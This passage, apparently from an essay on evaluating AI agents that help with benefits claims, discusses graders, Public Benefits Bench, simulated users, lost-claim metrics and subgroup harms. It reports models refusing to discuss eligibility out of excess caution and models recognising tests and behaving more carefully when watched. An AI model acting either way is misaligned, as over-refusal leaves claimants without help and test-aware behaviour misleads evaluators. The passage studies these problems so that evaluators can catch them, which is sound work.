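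Automated graders are also better at some judgements than others. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), automated grades matched human ones 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of models had 79% to 93% "adjacent" agreement with clinicians on a five-point scale. Adjacent agreement normally includes scores one point apart, so it is a looser standard than exact agreement.

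### What Public Benefits Bench measures

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests how well language models answer questions about SNAP. It has 459 scenarios covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands, and uses 230 of them for published scores. A scenario might involve someone in Indiana who has received a one-time work bonus. SNAP experts validated 2,931 criteria for good answers, and a model's score is the share of criteria it meets.

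One language model plays the client and another grades the answers. The grader agreed with the experts on about 81% of 124 sampled criteria. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 77%.

In the original study, from June, the average score was 28% for a single answer, 33% with web search, 53% with a longer conversation, and 58% with both. Vals AI concludes that models do better when they ask follow-up questions, as caseworkers do. This is plausible, but in the published sample conversation the simulated client asks the follow-up questions, so some of the improvement may come from the client's prompting.

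The benchmark is useful for testing an agent's knowledge of the rules, which affects both its advice and its ability to recognise a difficult case. But the models only talk, and don't fill in forms, sign in to accounts, wait on hold or find an available adviser. A model could explain correctly who belongs to a household and then enter "lives alone" on a form without asking the user.

There is also no separate score for recognising the limits of an answer. In the sample conversation, a client asks how long unused benefits stay on a card in Missouri. The model says it can't confirm which of two federal options the state uses, gives the state office's number and drafts the question to ask. The referral is sensible, but the published results don't show how often models do this or whether a client could reach the office.

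A test of knowledge can also reward a model for being too cautious. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* points out that a model judged only on accuracy might refuse to discuss eligibility, because it lacks some of the facts or because only state staff can decide. Refusing avoids a wrong answer but leaves the user without help. Propel combines human review, which it finds especially useful for understanding failures, with yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, checks for particular words and grading by a model.

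### Following real cases

Before giving an agent control, a charity can run it in the background. An adviser handles the case as usual, while the agent records what it would have done and when it would have escalated. This reveals obvious failures to escalate without risk to users, but it doesn't show how the council would have responded to the agent.

Once the agent works on real cases, the charity needs to mark those cases. The mark should include the agent's version and whether a person checked the form. Propel's proposal to identify AI-assisted applications would also let benefits offices look for unusual patterns. The office could store the mark in a data field that only the evaluators see, so that it doesn't influence decisions.

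Evaluators should next compare denials and lost claims, separating refusals on eligibility from cases that ended over a missing form or a missed deadline. The second group is better evidence of the agent's performance. A higher denial rate could even accompany better access, if the agent helped people apply who would otherwise have given up. A high success rate can also mislead, because an agent that escalates well will pass the hardest cases to people and keep the easier ones. Evaluators should therefore count every case the agent started, whoever finished it.

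A fair comparison also needs similar users in each group. If the charity can't offer the agent to everyone at once, it could choose by lottery who gets it first. Detecting an increase in lost claims from 5% to 8% would still take roughly 1,050 people in each group, under the usual statistical standards. A small charity would have to pool its results with other charities, and investigate each lost claim in the meantime.

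Evaluators should count how often people step in and how long they spend. The count should include corrections by advisers, calls by the provider's staff and help from relatives, which the agent's records may not show. Meta's human callers show why this matters, because the success rate of a service that quietly uses people is a poor measure of how well its agent works. Few interventions can mean that the agent works well or that it fails to ask for help, so evaluators should also check the lost claims.

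Following users after a handoff takes longer. The charity might ring the tenant after 30 days to ask whether the rent was paid, and again after 90 days to ask whether the council has demanded money back or she has lost access to anything. An online survey would miss the people who most needed the agent. Suppose the charity hands over 100 cases and reaches 70 of the users, 63 of whom have kept their benefit. That is 90% of the users it reached, but the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on what happened to the other 30.

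### When simulated users are too helpful

The tenant mentioned her grandson only near the end of a call. A simulated tenant might mention him in her first sentence, and the test would then not reveal the agent's failure to ask.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often gave more favourable ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations were least faithful for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

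Simulated users also make mistakes that help or harm the agent. *VAmoS Part Deux* excluded 305 calls in which the caller didn't follow its instructions, for example by giving a figure it was supposed to ask for. Because of such mistakes, *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent. It reports that the simulated user's most common failure barely shows in the agent's results.

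Such checks can miss bias in a simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four evaluation suites detected the alteration. Testers can reduce the risk by using several models to simulate users and by judging success by the institution's records rather than the simulated user's satisfaction. They should also pay people with limited digital access to work through some of the invented cases.

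### Agents that recognise tests

An agent may behave more carefully if it can tell that it is in a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues studied whether models can tell by giving them a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may be better at this. The result shows that models can recognise tests, but not how much this changes their behaviour.

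Features likely to reveal an escalation test to the agent include invented place names, perfectly tidy documents and a trap in every case. The matched twins help make the test less obvious, as do long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. The charity can also replay closed cases in the simulator and compare the agent's escalation rate with its rate on similar live cases. A large gap could mean that the agent behaves differently when tested, though the cases might differ in other ways.

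### Privacy and small groups

Realistic test cases come from real people. *BABA-Bench* uses fictional names and details but still asks researchers to treat the material as sensitive and not to try to identify anyone. Removing the tenant's name wouldn't be enough if a neighbour could recognise a 74-year-old whose grandson had just moved in. Her permission for the agent to handle her review doesn't cover using her calls in a test, so the charity should ask her separately and make clear that refusing won't affect the help she gets. It should also change details the test doesn't need and keep some cases unpublished, because developers may train their models on public ones.

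Averages can hide harm to the people who depend most on the agent. Suppose a charity has 200 clients, of whom 180 can use online services and 20 can't. It replaces an agent that loses 10% of claims for every kind of client.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| 180 clients who use online services | 18 lost (10%) | 9 lost (5%) |
| 20 clients who can't | 2 lost (10%) | 8 lost (40%) |
| All 200 | 20 lost (10%) | 17 lost (8.5%) |

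The overall figure improves, but clients without online access lose four times as many claims. Because that group has only 20 people, the new agent's true rate of lost claims for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The result is still a reason to stop and investigate.

Published tests have the same problem. *Public Benefits Bench* bases its results for overpayments and fraud on six questions, and those for replacement benefits on one. A test of escalation should include more users from small groups than their share of the population, report their results separately, and weight them only when calculating the overall average. In the field, publishing results for very small groups can compromise privacy, because a table about three people may identify them. The charity can instead publish figures combined over a longer period, but its advisers should still review every lost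 claim in those groups as it happens.
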